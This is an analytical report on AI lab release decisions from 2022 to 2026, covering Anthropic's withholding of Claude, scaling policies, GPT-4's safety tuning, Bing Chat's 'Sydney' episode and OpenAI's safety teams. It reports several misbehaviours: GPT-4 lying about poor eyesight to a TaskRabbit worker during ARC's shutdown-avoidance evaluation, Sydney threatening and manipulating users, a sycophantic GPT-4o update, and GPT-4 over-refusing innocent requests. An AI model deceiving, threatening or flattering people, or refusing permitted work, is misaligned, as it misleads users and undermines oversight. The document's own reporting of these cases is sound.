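These accounts are anonymous, and some of the sources may enjoy telling a story about Altman's rivalry with Amodei. Still, the evidence that Claude affected the timing of ChatGPT is now much better than when the commenter guessed 30%. The commenter's larger claim, that Claude was a major reason for developing ChatGPT at all, looks weaker. OpenAI already had the model, a chat interface and a rough launch date, which the rumour seems to have moved.

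Anthropic had also published a paper on RLHF in April 2022, and anyone at OpenAI who had read it knew that Anthropic could build a chatbot. They couldn't know whether Anthropic meant to release one.

Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. The comparison leaves out how little OpenAI knew. A company can't reassure a rival by holding back in secret, and a rival that expects to be beaten to market has a reason to go first. If Anthropic had said publicly that it had a strong chatbot and wouldn't release it before anyone else did, OpenAI might have waited for GPT-4, but the announcement itself might also have started the race.

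It's also uncertain how rivals would have reacted to a public Claude. Other chatbots released in 2022 attracted little attention. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August, and the start-up Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September. Claude was probably a better assistant than either, but a company of 50 people might have offered it to a few business customers, as Anthropic mostly did in March 2023, rather than as a free website for everyone. Amodei told Kamath that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful these models were. A release would have been news mainly to the public, investors and the managers of large technology companies. He thought the managers' reaction mattered a lot, and told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that Google's reaction to ChatGPT might be ten times more important than anything else.

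If the first good public chatbot was always going to set off the boom, and if the Reuters account is right, the effect of Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude depends on the alternative it is compared with.

| What Anthropic might have done | When the boom starts | Difference from what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Released Claude as soon as it was trained | Late May to late August 2022 | 3 to 6 months earlier |
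| Held Claude back while word got out, as it did | 30 November 2022 | None |
| Kept Claude completely secret, or never built it | As late as 14 March 2023 | Up to 15 weeks later |

Amodei gets his "few months" by comparing what happened with an early release. His critics compare it with a world in which Anthropic never built Claude, and by that measure the company may have sped things up by almost as much. Amodei's comparison is the right one for judging his choice that summer, when Claude already existed. The critics' is better for judging whether a safety-minded company should build frontier models at all, since it can't count on keeping them secret.

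Each month in the table is also a month of delay to the boom. If Christiano is right that about half of any slowdown later disappears, a three-month delay to AI progress would eventually shrink to about six weeks.

### Google and DeepMind kept chatbots back too

Google had unreleased chatbots before Anthropic existed. It described Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in May 2021, and in August 2022 it let small groups try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations. Google worried mainly about its reputation. At a staff meeting that CNBC reported on in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a start-up, because people expect to trust the answers they get from it.

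DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, had trained a chatbot called Sparrow on human preferences. DeepMind presented it as research and reported that people who tried to make it break its rules succeeded 8% of the time. In January 2023 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told TIME that he was considering a private test of Sparrow later that year. He wanted it to do things ChatGPT couldn't, such as cite its sources.

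Google had held back for a reason that had little to do with a race, so it stopped waiting once that looked riskier than releasing. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out, it announced Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. Anthropic had held back to avoid starting a race, and that reason no longer applied once the race had started. Both companies opened their chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's release.

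Amodei described the decision to hold Claude back as a "one-time overhang", a term that also fits Google, which had its own unreleased chatbot. Once one company releases a chatbot, others that have finished theirs can follow within weeks, so holding chatbots back can delay the start of a race but also make it more intense.

Holding a product back can also drive away the people who built it. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who led much of Google's chatbot work, left in 2021 after the company declined to release their chatbot. They then founded Character.AI.

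### The delay as a costly signal

The best-known defence of Anthropic's decision came from a member of OpenAI's board. In October 2023 Helen Toner, with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published a report on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. They wrote it for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A *costly signal* is a statement or action that carries a price if the sender backs down, which makes it more believable than ordinary talk. The report distinguishes four kinds:

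- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying a price at the outset, for example by building testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** taking on a price that falls due later, such as continuing inspections.
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research on models that are easier to interpret.

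Toner and her co-authors classed the delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it couldn't recover. They thought the delay had made the company's commitment to safety more credible and had shown that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. They were less impressed by the long safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-4. Altman reportedly criticized Toner for the comparison a few weeks before she and other directors fired him.

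Timing is a problem for their reading, because a signal has to reach people and Anthropic didn't tell the public about the delay until March 2023, when it was about to sell Claude. The people who most needed the signal were at OpenAI in November 2022, and they heard a rumour that suggested the opposite.

Anthropic also recovered some of what it lost by waiting. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety trusted Amodei more because he had held Claude back, and such trust helps a company hire researchers who could work anywhere. By the report's definitions, that makes the delay at least partly a reducible cost. The commercial loss was also temporary. According to the Reuters story, Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, and the balance shifted in late 2025 with an update to Claude Code, its programming tool.

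Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is evidence of caution only if a less careful company would have released it sooner. Google held back chatbots for years to protect its reputation, but it had a large business at risk and Anthropic had almost none. A young company that needs money and has an impressive product would normally release it, so the delay is decent evidence that Amodei meant what he said in 2022. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do later, with more investors and more to lose.

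### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

Some people took the 2022 decision as a standing policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen talked to Amodei in late October 2022, while Claude was still private, and came away with a similar understanding. In Branwen's account, Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to go first.

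In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo called by some measures the most capable AI system then publicly available. On LessWrong, several people accused the company of breaking a promise. Others answered that, whatever Anthropic had promised, it had hardly moved the frontier, because Claude 3 was only slightly better than the year-old GPT-4 and did worse on some tests than a newer version of GPT-4.

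An Anthropic researcher who joined in 2023 denied that there had been a promise. The researcher remembered staff saying they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, but had always understood this as general strategy. Anthropic's public documents support the denial. *Core views* doesn't promise that Anthropic will stay behind other developers. It says that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working with systems "far behind the frontier".

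Anthropic was more ambitious in a pitch to investors, which TechCrunch reported on in April 2023. It predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The pitch doesn't strictly contradict what Moskovitz and Branwen heard, because Anthropic could in principle have trained the best models and released only weaker ones, though it's hard to imagine many investors funding that plan.

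Anthropic seems to have broken no public commitment but let a useful misunderstanding stand. Branwen's description of the strategy matches what the company was doing with Claude that month, so it was probably accurate at the time. People who gave Anthropic money, labour or goodwill because of that strategy had good reason to expect an announcement when it changed.

### From a pause commitment to Claude Mythos Preview

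In September 2023, Anthropic replaced its informal policy with a written one, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Core views* had said that Anthropic would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic was now tying its hands, in the costly-signal report's terms, by committing to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

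Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 to limit how rivals would react, while its 2023 scaling policy addressed the danger from its own models. A model that passes every safety test can still lead competitors to speed up their work. The 2023 policy would have allowed Anthropic to release the first Claude, since it let the company sell much stronger models with ordinary precautions. With this change, Anthropic largely stopped treating capability externalities as a reason to delay a release.

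Amodei hoped the policy would pressure competitors to adopt similar ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned Perrigo in 2024 that such voluntary promises "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

Anthropic loosened its promise less than two years later. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans and regular risk reports, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. GovAI summarised the main justification as a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

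In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, an Anthropic insider expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". The insider pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair defence against a charge of dishonesty, but it also means that the original commitment was a weaker signal than it looked, because the company had kept the right to drop it in just the situation where it would be constraining.

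The collective action argument could have justified releasing Claude in 2022. Anthropic was much smaller then, a rival was likely to release a chatbot eventually, and waiting alone was expensive. Amodei waited anyway and still says that doing so gained time. The argument is stronger in 2026, since Anthropic now competes with several companies that are already racing, but it differs from his account of 2022 on what one company can achieve by holding back.

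Six weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, attributes the decision against general release largely to the model's skill at hacking. In tests it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. A footnote adds that the scaling policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the release. Anthropic had judged that the catastrophic risks covered by the policy remained low.

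The reasoning was very different from that of 2022. Anthropic kept quiet about the first Claude, but it published more than 200 pages on Mythos Preview, including benchmark results far above those of its previous models, which must have encouraged competitors. Its aim this time was to let defenders repair their software before attackers got a similar tool. That can work even if rivals know the model exists, as long as they take longer to match it than defenders take to fix the flaws. A head start is also useful in software because its makers can patch a flaw once they know about it.

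According to index.vn, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and suggested that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group. He was a competitor, but the charge is plausible, since a company gains a lot of attention by announcing that its product is too dangerous to sell. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no such rivalry with Anthropic, found the security risks credible and thought that extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

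Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less capable model. According to mythos.one, a website about the model, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, after giving the preview to 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Defenders had nine weeks between the announcement and that release, which helps only with the flaws they found and patched in that time.

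## GPT-4's months of safety tuning and the early launch of Bing Chat

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent about seven months testing and tuning it, and released it on 14 March 2023. But Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had early access to the model, had already put a version into its search engine, Bing, on 7 February. Within days, Bing's chatbot had insulted users and told a journalist that it loved him.

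Both products started from the same model, so they offer a rough comparison between a chatbot with months of extra tuning and one without. The comparison bears on Oliver Habryka's claim that commercial chatbots needed RLHF, and on whether a company can slow a race by waiting. It is far from clean, because Microsoft also added web search and its own instructions.

### OpenAI's work between August and March

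OpenAI almost certainly meant pretraining by "finished training", since the RLHF came afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a 2023 document on the model's risks and safeguards, gives the length of the safety work before launch as six months, though an early copy gave eight.

The work began with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts in subjects such as chemistry, nuclear risk, computer security and law. The raw pretrained model was hard for them to test, so they used an early version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Making a model easier to use can therefore help people find out how dangerous it is, as well as help a company sell it.

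The experts compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In some cases it saved several hours of research, mostly by finding and explaining public information. They couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. It could explain security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, tested whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid shutdown. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. GPT-4 failed at the overall task, but it got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

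ARC couldn't fine-tune the model and had no access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI dates its own adversarial test of the launch version to 10 March, four days before release. The red-teaming started early enough to shape the training, but it was a weaker check on the released model.

OpenAI changed GPT-4's behaviour mainly through RLHF, telling contractors to reward refusals of certain requests and appropriate answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. After this training, GPT-4 still misbehaved in situations that the instructions hadn't covered, but it also refused innocent requests and hedged too much.

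To correct both, OpenAI used its rubric-based GPT-4 classifier. The technique, which it called rule-based reward models, worked like this:

1. The classifier read GPT-4's answer (sometimes with the prompt) and a rubric that a person had written.
2. It put the answer in a category, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, an answer with forbidden content, or a safe answer.
3. The category determined an extra reward during reinforcement learning. GPT-4 earned it for refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful, and for not refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be safe.

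OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and used the classifier to check that GPT-4 didn't refuse them. This step wasn't needed to prevent harm, but OpenAI needed it for its paying customers, because an assistant that refuses ordinary questions is annoying to use.

The other large project was reducing *hallucinations*, false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. For general questions, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong and trained its reward models on new human comparisons. For questions about a supplied text, GPT-4 listed the unsupported claims in its own answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked it again, up to five times. When this succeeded, OpenAI used the original and the rewrite as a worse and a better answer to train on. The procedure closely resembles the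 critiques and revisions in Constitutional AI, but it was meant to improve accuracy rather than harmlessness.

The work on general questions depended on ChatGPT's release, which gave OpenAI a large supply of real mistakes. If OpenAI had kept its chatbots private until GPT-4 was ready, it would have needed another way to find those mistakes.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
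| Answering forbidden requests | 82% less often |
| Following OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests | 29% more often |
| Toxic text on a public set of prompts | 0.73% of outputs, down from 6.48% |
| Avoiding false claims on general questions | 19 percentage points better |
| Avoiding unsupported claims about a supplied text | 29 percentage points better |

These are large improvements, but GPT-3.5 was an older and weaker model, and it had also received RLHF. Some of the gain must come from GPT-4's better pretraining, so the table can't show how much the seven months contributed. Comparing the early and launch versions of GPT-4 would be more informative, but OpenAI mostly published hand-picked examples for that comparison. It also admitted that its safeguards remained "brittle in some cases". A later edition of the system card adds that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code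 that it refused in English.

### Forecasts of a race

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tried to estimate how much the launch might speed up AI development. It worried about "acceleration risk", its term for the risk that competition would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It gave this risk as one reason for the months of safety work.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in prediction competitions and asked how changing aspects of GPT-4's launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and announcing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

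OpenAI neither waited the extra six months nor launched GPT-4 quietly. On 14 March it opened the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers, started a waiting list for developers and gave a demonstration in a live broadcast. It explained that recent launches had shown the limits of a quiet announcement when a product offers something new and easy to use. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had introduced with little more than a blog post. It gave no reason for not waiting. Some readers guessed that OpenAI saw little benefit in waiting longer after already waiting so long.

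OpenAI published the direction of the forecasts but not their size. If the forecasters thought six months would make only a slight difference, releasing GPT-4 in March was easier to defend, but nobody outside the company can check whether they did. OpenAI described the method as experimental. The company deserves some credit for reporting advice it didn't take.

In hindsight, OpenAI could probably have waited until September 2023 to release GPT-4 and still been first, since Claude 3 came out a year after GPT-4 did. OpenAI couldn't have been sure of this lead in March, and competitors may have caught up partly because they saw from GPT-4 what was possible. Waiting also wouldn't have prevented the boom that ChatGPT had already started.

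A separate OpenAI study concluded that GPT-4 would most likely have an international effect by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. The Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, two days after GPT-4's release. But Baidu had announced the product in February, when the rival product was ChatGPT, so GPT-4 can't have prompted it.

Another weakness of a further delay would have been that GPT-4 was already running in Bing, so OpenAI would also have had to persuade Microsoft to remove it.

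### Bing Chat in India and at launch

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. By Gupta's account, it became rude when compared to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that no one would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they closely resembled those other users saw three months later. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023), Gupta had provoked the chatbot by swearing at it and threatening to expose it, though a search assistant should be able to cope with an angry customer.

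Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, at an event where Sam Altman appeared, as a preview for people on a waiting list. OpenAI's forecasters had recommended a quieter approach, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose then talked to the chatbot for two hours. It told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he wasn't happily married. Mollman (2023) reported that the conversation left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened".

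Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran Microsoft's consumer marketing, also argued that month that nobody can build a perfect product in a lab and that companies have to test with people, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. This is a reasonable case for a trial like the one in India. But the trial had produced Gupta's complaint 11 weeks before the launch, and Microsoft either missed it or went ahead anyway. Semafor criticised the company for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India.

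Microsoft responded to the February conversations by limiting Bing to five messages per chat and 50 per day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing's search and AI work, said very long chats could confuse the model and lead to a tone "that we did not intend". Bing also began ending conversations when people asked about Sydney or its feelings. The cap was crude but made two-hour arguments with Bing unlikely, and Microsoft soon began to raise it.

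### The safety board and the test it didn't approve

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit and dated its procedures to 2021. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. Their staff then documented the risks they found and what they had done about them, and the board considered this evidence before a model's first release or its use in a product. Microsoft reviewed the finished product separately. Microsoft said the board had reviewed GPT-4.

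Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, challenged this account in a June 2024 New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished. He said he had been told that Microsoft began the Indian test without the board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it received reports of Bing's strange behaviour. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed this and said that a predecessor to the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. The denial damaged Kokotajlo's credibility. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Microsoft had denied his only specific complaint in the story.

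In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. It supported Kokotajlo, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Microsoft had gone ahead in India without the board's clearance, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the test, which is hard to reconcile with that advice. Perhaps lower-level staff gave it, or the account confuses the test with the February launch.

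OpenAI's board learned by accident about what an employee called "the breach" in India. According to the New Yorker's account, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, the employee stopped board member Tasha McCauley as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about it. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. CryptoRank reported that the episode was one of the warning signs that led the board to briefly fire him in November 2023.

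The sources disagree about which model Microsoft used in India.

| Who | When | Model used in India |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, to The Verge | February 2023 | "Earlier models", in tests that began in late 2020 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2024 | A then-unreleased version of GPT-4, as some OpenAI staff believed |
| Microsoft, to The New York Times | June 2024 | Not GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model |
| The New Yorker, as Madhyamam reports it | April 2026 | GPT-4 |
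| The New Yorker, as thezvi quotes it | April 2026 | "An early version of ChatGPT" |
| Microsoft, as Madhyamam reports it | After the New Yorker investigation | GPT-4 |

Most of these accounts are consistent if Microsoft began testing Sydney with older models in 2020 and switched to an early GPT-4 in the second half of 2022. The exception is Microsoft's June 2024 denial, which the company has since contradicted. Its later confirmation is good evidence because Microsoft had nothing to gain from it. "An early version of ChatGPT" may be loose wording for a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also named GPT-4 when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. None of this proves which model insulted Gupta, but GPT-4 is the most likely, given the date and the similarity of later conversations.

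Campbell testified that the model posed no major risk, and that she objected because she wanted safety procedures that people reliably follow. That is the right way to see the Indian test, where Microsoft skipped the review. The February launch is more troubling in one respect, because by Microsoft's account reviewers did approve it, even though the chatbot had already threatened a user with irrelevance and doom. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of launching so early with an unreleased model, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

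### What is known about Bing Chat's training

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) confirms that the product ran on GPT-4 and describes the system around it. Microsoft began studying the model in late summer 2022, working with OpenAI to try to make it produce harmful answers with no safeguards in place. Microsoft staff later tested the Bing application in several rounds.

Each time a user writes to Bing Chat, the system sends GPT-4 the new message, the recent conversation, the top web search results and a standing set of instructions, which Microsoft calls the metaprompt. Separate classifiers check the user's messages and the model's output for harmful text. If they find any, the system can withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Windows Central reported that after the launch Microsoft was using RLHF data to improve the chat.

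Microsoft hasn't disclosed how the model had been fine-tuned before February. It could have used the raw pretrained GPT-4 with some training of its own, the early instruction-following version that OpenAI gave its red team, or a later version. Many outsiders guessed that Microsoft fine-tuned the August model separately, without OpenAI's RLHF. Their main evidence was that Bing tended to repeat itself, as pretrained models do. But the system feeds the recent conversation back to the model, so in a long chat even a model with some RLHF may copy the pattern of its earlier answers.

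Bing Chat very likely had less tuning than the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March, since OpenAI was still working on that model when Bing launched. The claim that Bing had no RLHF at all is a guess.

### Bing Chat as evidence about RLHF

Habryka took Bing Chat as evidence that a chatbot without proper RLHF wasn't commercially viable. This would support his earlier argument that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models. Others replied that poor training data and web retrieval could explain Bing's behaviour.

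Retrieval probably explains some of Bing's hostility. Bing could look up news stories and posts about itself, including complaints from the people it was talking to. In February, when a student asked Bing for its opinion of him, it found that he had published its secret instructions and called him a threat, which it couldn't have done without web access. But the chatbot was already hostile in its conversation with Gupta, which took place before there was any press coverage of Sydney. Search results could still have supplied other unpleasant text, but their argument about whether Gupta would report the chatbot doesn't seem to have depended on it.

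Poor training data is harder to rule out and to separate from Habryka's explanation. If Microsoft trained Bing Chat to imitate example conversations and the examples were bad, better examples might have fixed its behavior without reinforcement learning, which would fit Christiano's view of imitation. He had also argued that developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder techniques. Microsoft's cap on chat length is a good example, since it stopped the worst conversations within days, though it also removed much of what people wanted from a chatbot.

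GPT-4's release a month later supports Habryka's view, since OpenAI sold the same underlying model with no comparable scandal. But OpenAI had added the rubric-based rewards, the red-teaming, the work on hallucinations and several more months of labour, and its chatbot couldn't yet search the web. The contrast is good evidence that careful post-training prevents embarrassing behaviour, but it can't show that reinforcement learning was the part that mattered.

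Bing Chat's commercial viability is also a doubtful test of RLHF. In 2016 Microsoft quickly withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay after it began posting racist messages, but the company kept Bing Chat running. In a blog post of 15 February, quoted in Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* (2023), Microsoft called people's use of Bing for "social entertainment" an example of a new technology finding an unexpected market. In March it announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. Bing gained little on Google that year, but Google's hold on search is enough to explain that.

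Habryka was right that bad answers hurt a large company, since Microsoft had to restrict Bing Chat ten days after launching it. But he went too far in treating Bing as proof that a chatbot can't be sold without RLHF. It is unclear how Bing Chat was trained, but Microsoft was selling it with visible faults and chose to fix it while the public was using it.

### How much the waiting achieved

Bing's first two weeks make OpenAI's seven months of tuning look less like a sacrifice. Most of the tuning made GPT-4 more attractive to customers as well as safer. Businesses want fewer invented facts, toxic answers and pointless refusals, whatever they think about AI risk. OpenAI's launch partners told the company that GPT-4 made it easier to build applications that had been possible with GPT-3.5 but too fiddly to pursue. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, so the externality came mostly from making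 the model more useful, not from increasing its raw ability.

A purely commercial company would also have spent some of the months before GPT-4's release on safety tuning. The GPT-4 system card lists acceleration as one of several reasons for the delay, but doesn't separate the time OpenAI needed to finish the product from any extra time it waited to avoid a race. That extra time could have been months or nothing. OpenAI's own researchers had GPT-4 from August 2022 and could build on it while they tuned it, so the delay slowed outsiders more than it slowed OpenAI.

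GPT-4 was harder to hold back than Claude had been in 2022, because Microsoft already had the model and didn't have to catch up. Counting from August, OpenAI's customers got GPT-4 after about seven months, people in the Bing preview got it after less than six, and some users in India probably got it after about three, without knowing what they were testing.

OpenAI tried to restrain Microsoft through private advice and a joint board, but neither changed the outcome. It might have done better by giving Microsoft only a tuned version of the model, or by making access depend on the board's approval, with a real penalty for going ahead without it. Either demand would have been difficult to make of the company that supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money.

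## Whether commercially useful safety work earned influence inside labs

Safety researchers depend on their employers much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft. Some have argued that commercially useful work strengthens the researchers' position, because a company that sells products built with a safety team's methods has a reason to fund the team and to listen when it objects to a launch. If they are right, RLHF may have been worth speeding up AI progress by some weeks, even if it did little for alignment directly.

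### The argument for being useful

In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its API and announced that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. Its alignment team, which until then had mostly cost money, had made something that customers chose.

In 2023, Anthropic extended the argument to other companies, suggesting that profitable alignment research might persuade them to invest in safety. It thought they might also invest more in detecting failures. It is harder to persuade companies to fund detection, because customers who will pay for a well-behaved model will rarely pay to learn that a model is unsafe.

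*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both aims, lists product launches among the benefits of alignment work and advises alignment researchers to keep up with capabilities research, partly so that they can get their own work into frontier models. Jan Leike, who ran alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company for a related reason. He wrote in 2024 that he had thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research.

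For useful work to earn real influence, all of these things have to happen:

- Useful methods bring a safety team staff and computing power.
- Those resources give the team a say in how models behave.
- The team then gets a say in whether and when the company releases them.
- The company still listens when listening costs it money.

If each step succeeds 70% of the time once the previous one has, the whole sequence succeeds only 24% of the time.

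### Superalignment and the missing computing power

Leike's career is a good test of whether commercially useful safety work brings resources. OODA Loop noted when he resigned that he had worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Few safety researchers had done more for their employer's revenue.

In July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. This looked like the kind of reward that commercially useful safety work should earn, according to the influence argument.

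The promise was smaller than it sounded because the 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total tripled every year, that amount would be about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three. OpenAI also didn't explain how it would calculate the 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quoted a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

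The team got far less under any of these interpretations. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people who knew its work, and all said it never received close to 20%. It had an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

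Read literally, the promise covered work on superintelligence alignment anywhere in the company, and OpenAI could have delivered most of it as late as 2027. But Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI closed the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. He lost that influence in November 2023, when he voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever's influence had come from co-founding OpenAI and from a career spent making neural networks more capable. Leike had the record of useful safety work, but it didn't get him the chips.

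Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to fire Altman, so the team may have been punished for Sutskever's vote. Another said the team had been short from the start. That would weaken the influence argument more, because a co-founder's backing and the success of ChatGPT would not have been enough to get the team what it needed even before the quarrel.

OpenAI seems to have rewarded commercially useful safety projects without giving the people behind them much influence. It had strong commercial reasons to keep funding RLHF. The Superalignment team's best-known paper, from December 2023, tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, a question with no immediate commercial demand. A company with no interest in safety would have allocated its computing power in much the same way, though it probably wouldn't have announced the team.

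Companies can also adopt a method without hiring the people who invented it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that the leading labs adopted RLHF only to stay competitive, and a company with that motive can hire engineers to run it without having a safety team.

### Who decides what the model learns

Researchers who work on training influence how models behave. Whoever writes the instructions for contractors, or the rubric for an AI judge, decides what the model learns to refuse. OpenAI's work on GPT-4's refusals is a clear case of alignment methods shaping a product that many millions of people used.

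But product teams can also use feedback-based training to pursue their own goals. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in its trials liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, admitted that launching it had been the wrong decision, and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block future launches.

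In this case, human feedback made the model more popular and less honest, and the people who noticed had too little influence to stop it. They gained some influence afterwards because the launch had gone badly in public.

### The departures of 2024 and the reorganisations

Explaining his resignation, Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generations of models. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers from various teams who left in the same period.

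John Schulman, who took over alignment research after Leike left, gave a different account. When he moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote that he wasn't leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. He co-authored the InstructGPT paper, so his account is as good as Leike's as evidence of how much influence useful work can bring. But he also co-founded OpenAI, which may have had more to do with how well he was treated.

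OpenAI continued to reorganize its safety staff. In October 2024 it dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, and in February 2026 it dissolved a small group called Mission Alignment. When it closed Superalignment, it said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Integration may well give safety researchers more influence on the current model, but it leaves fewer people assigned to the risks of later ones.

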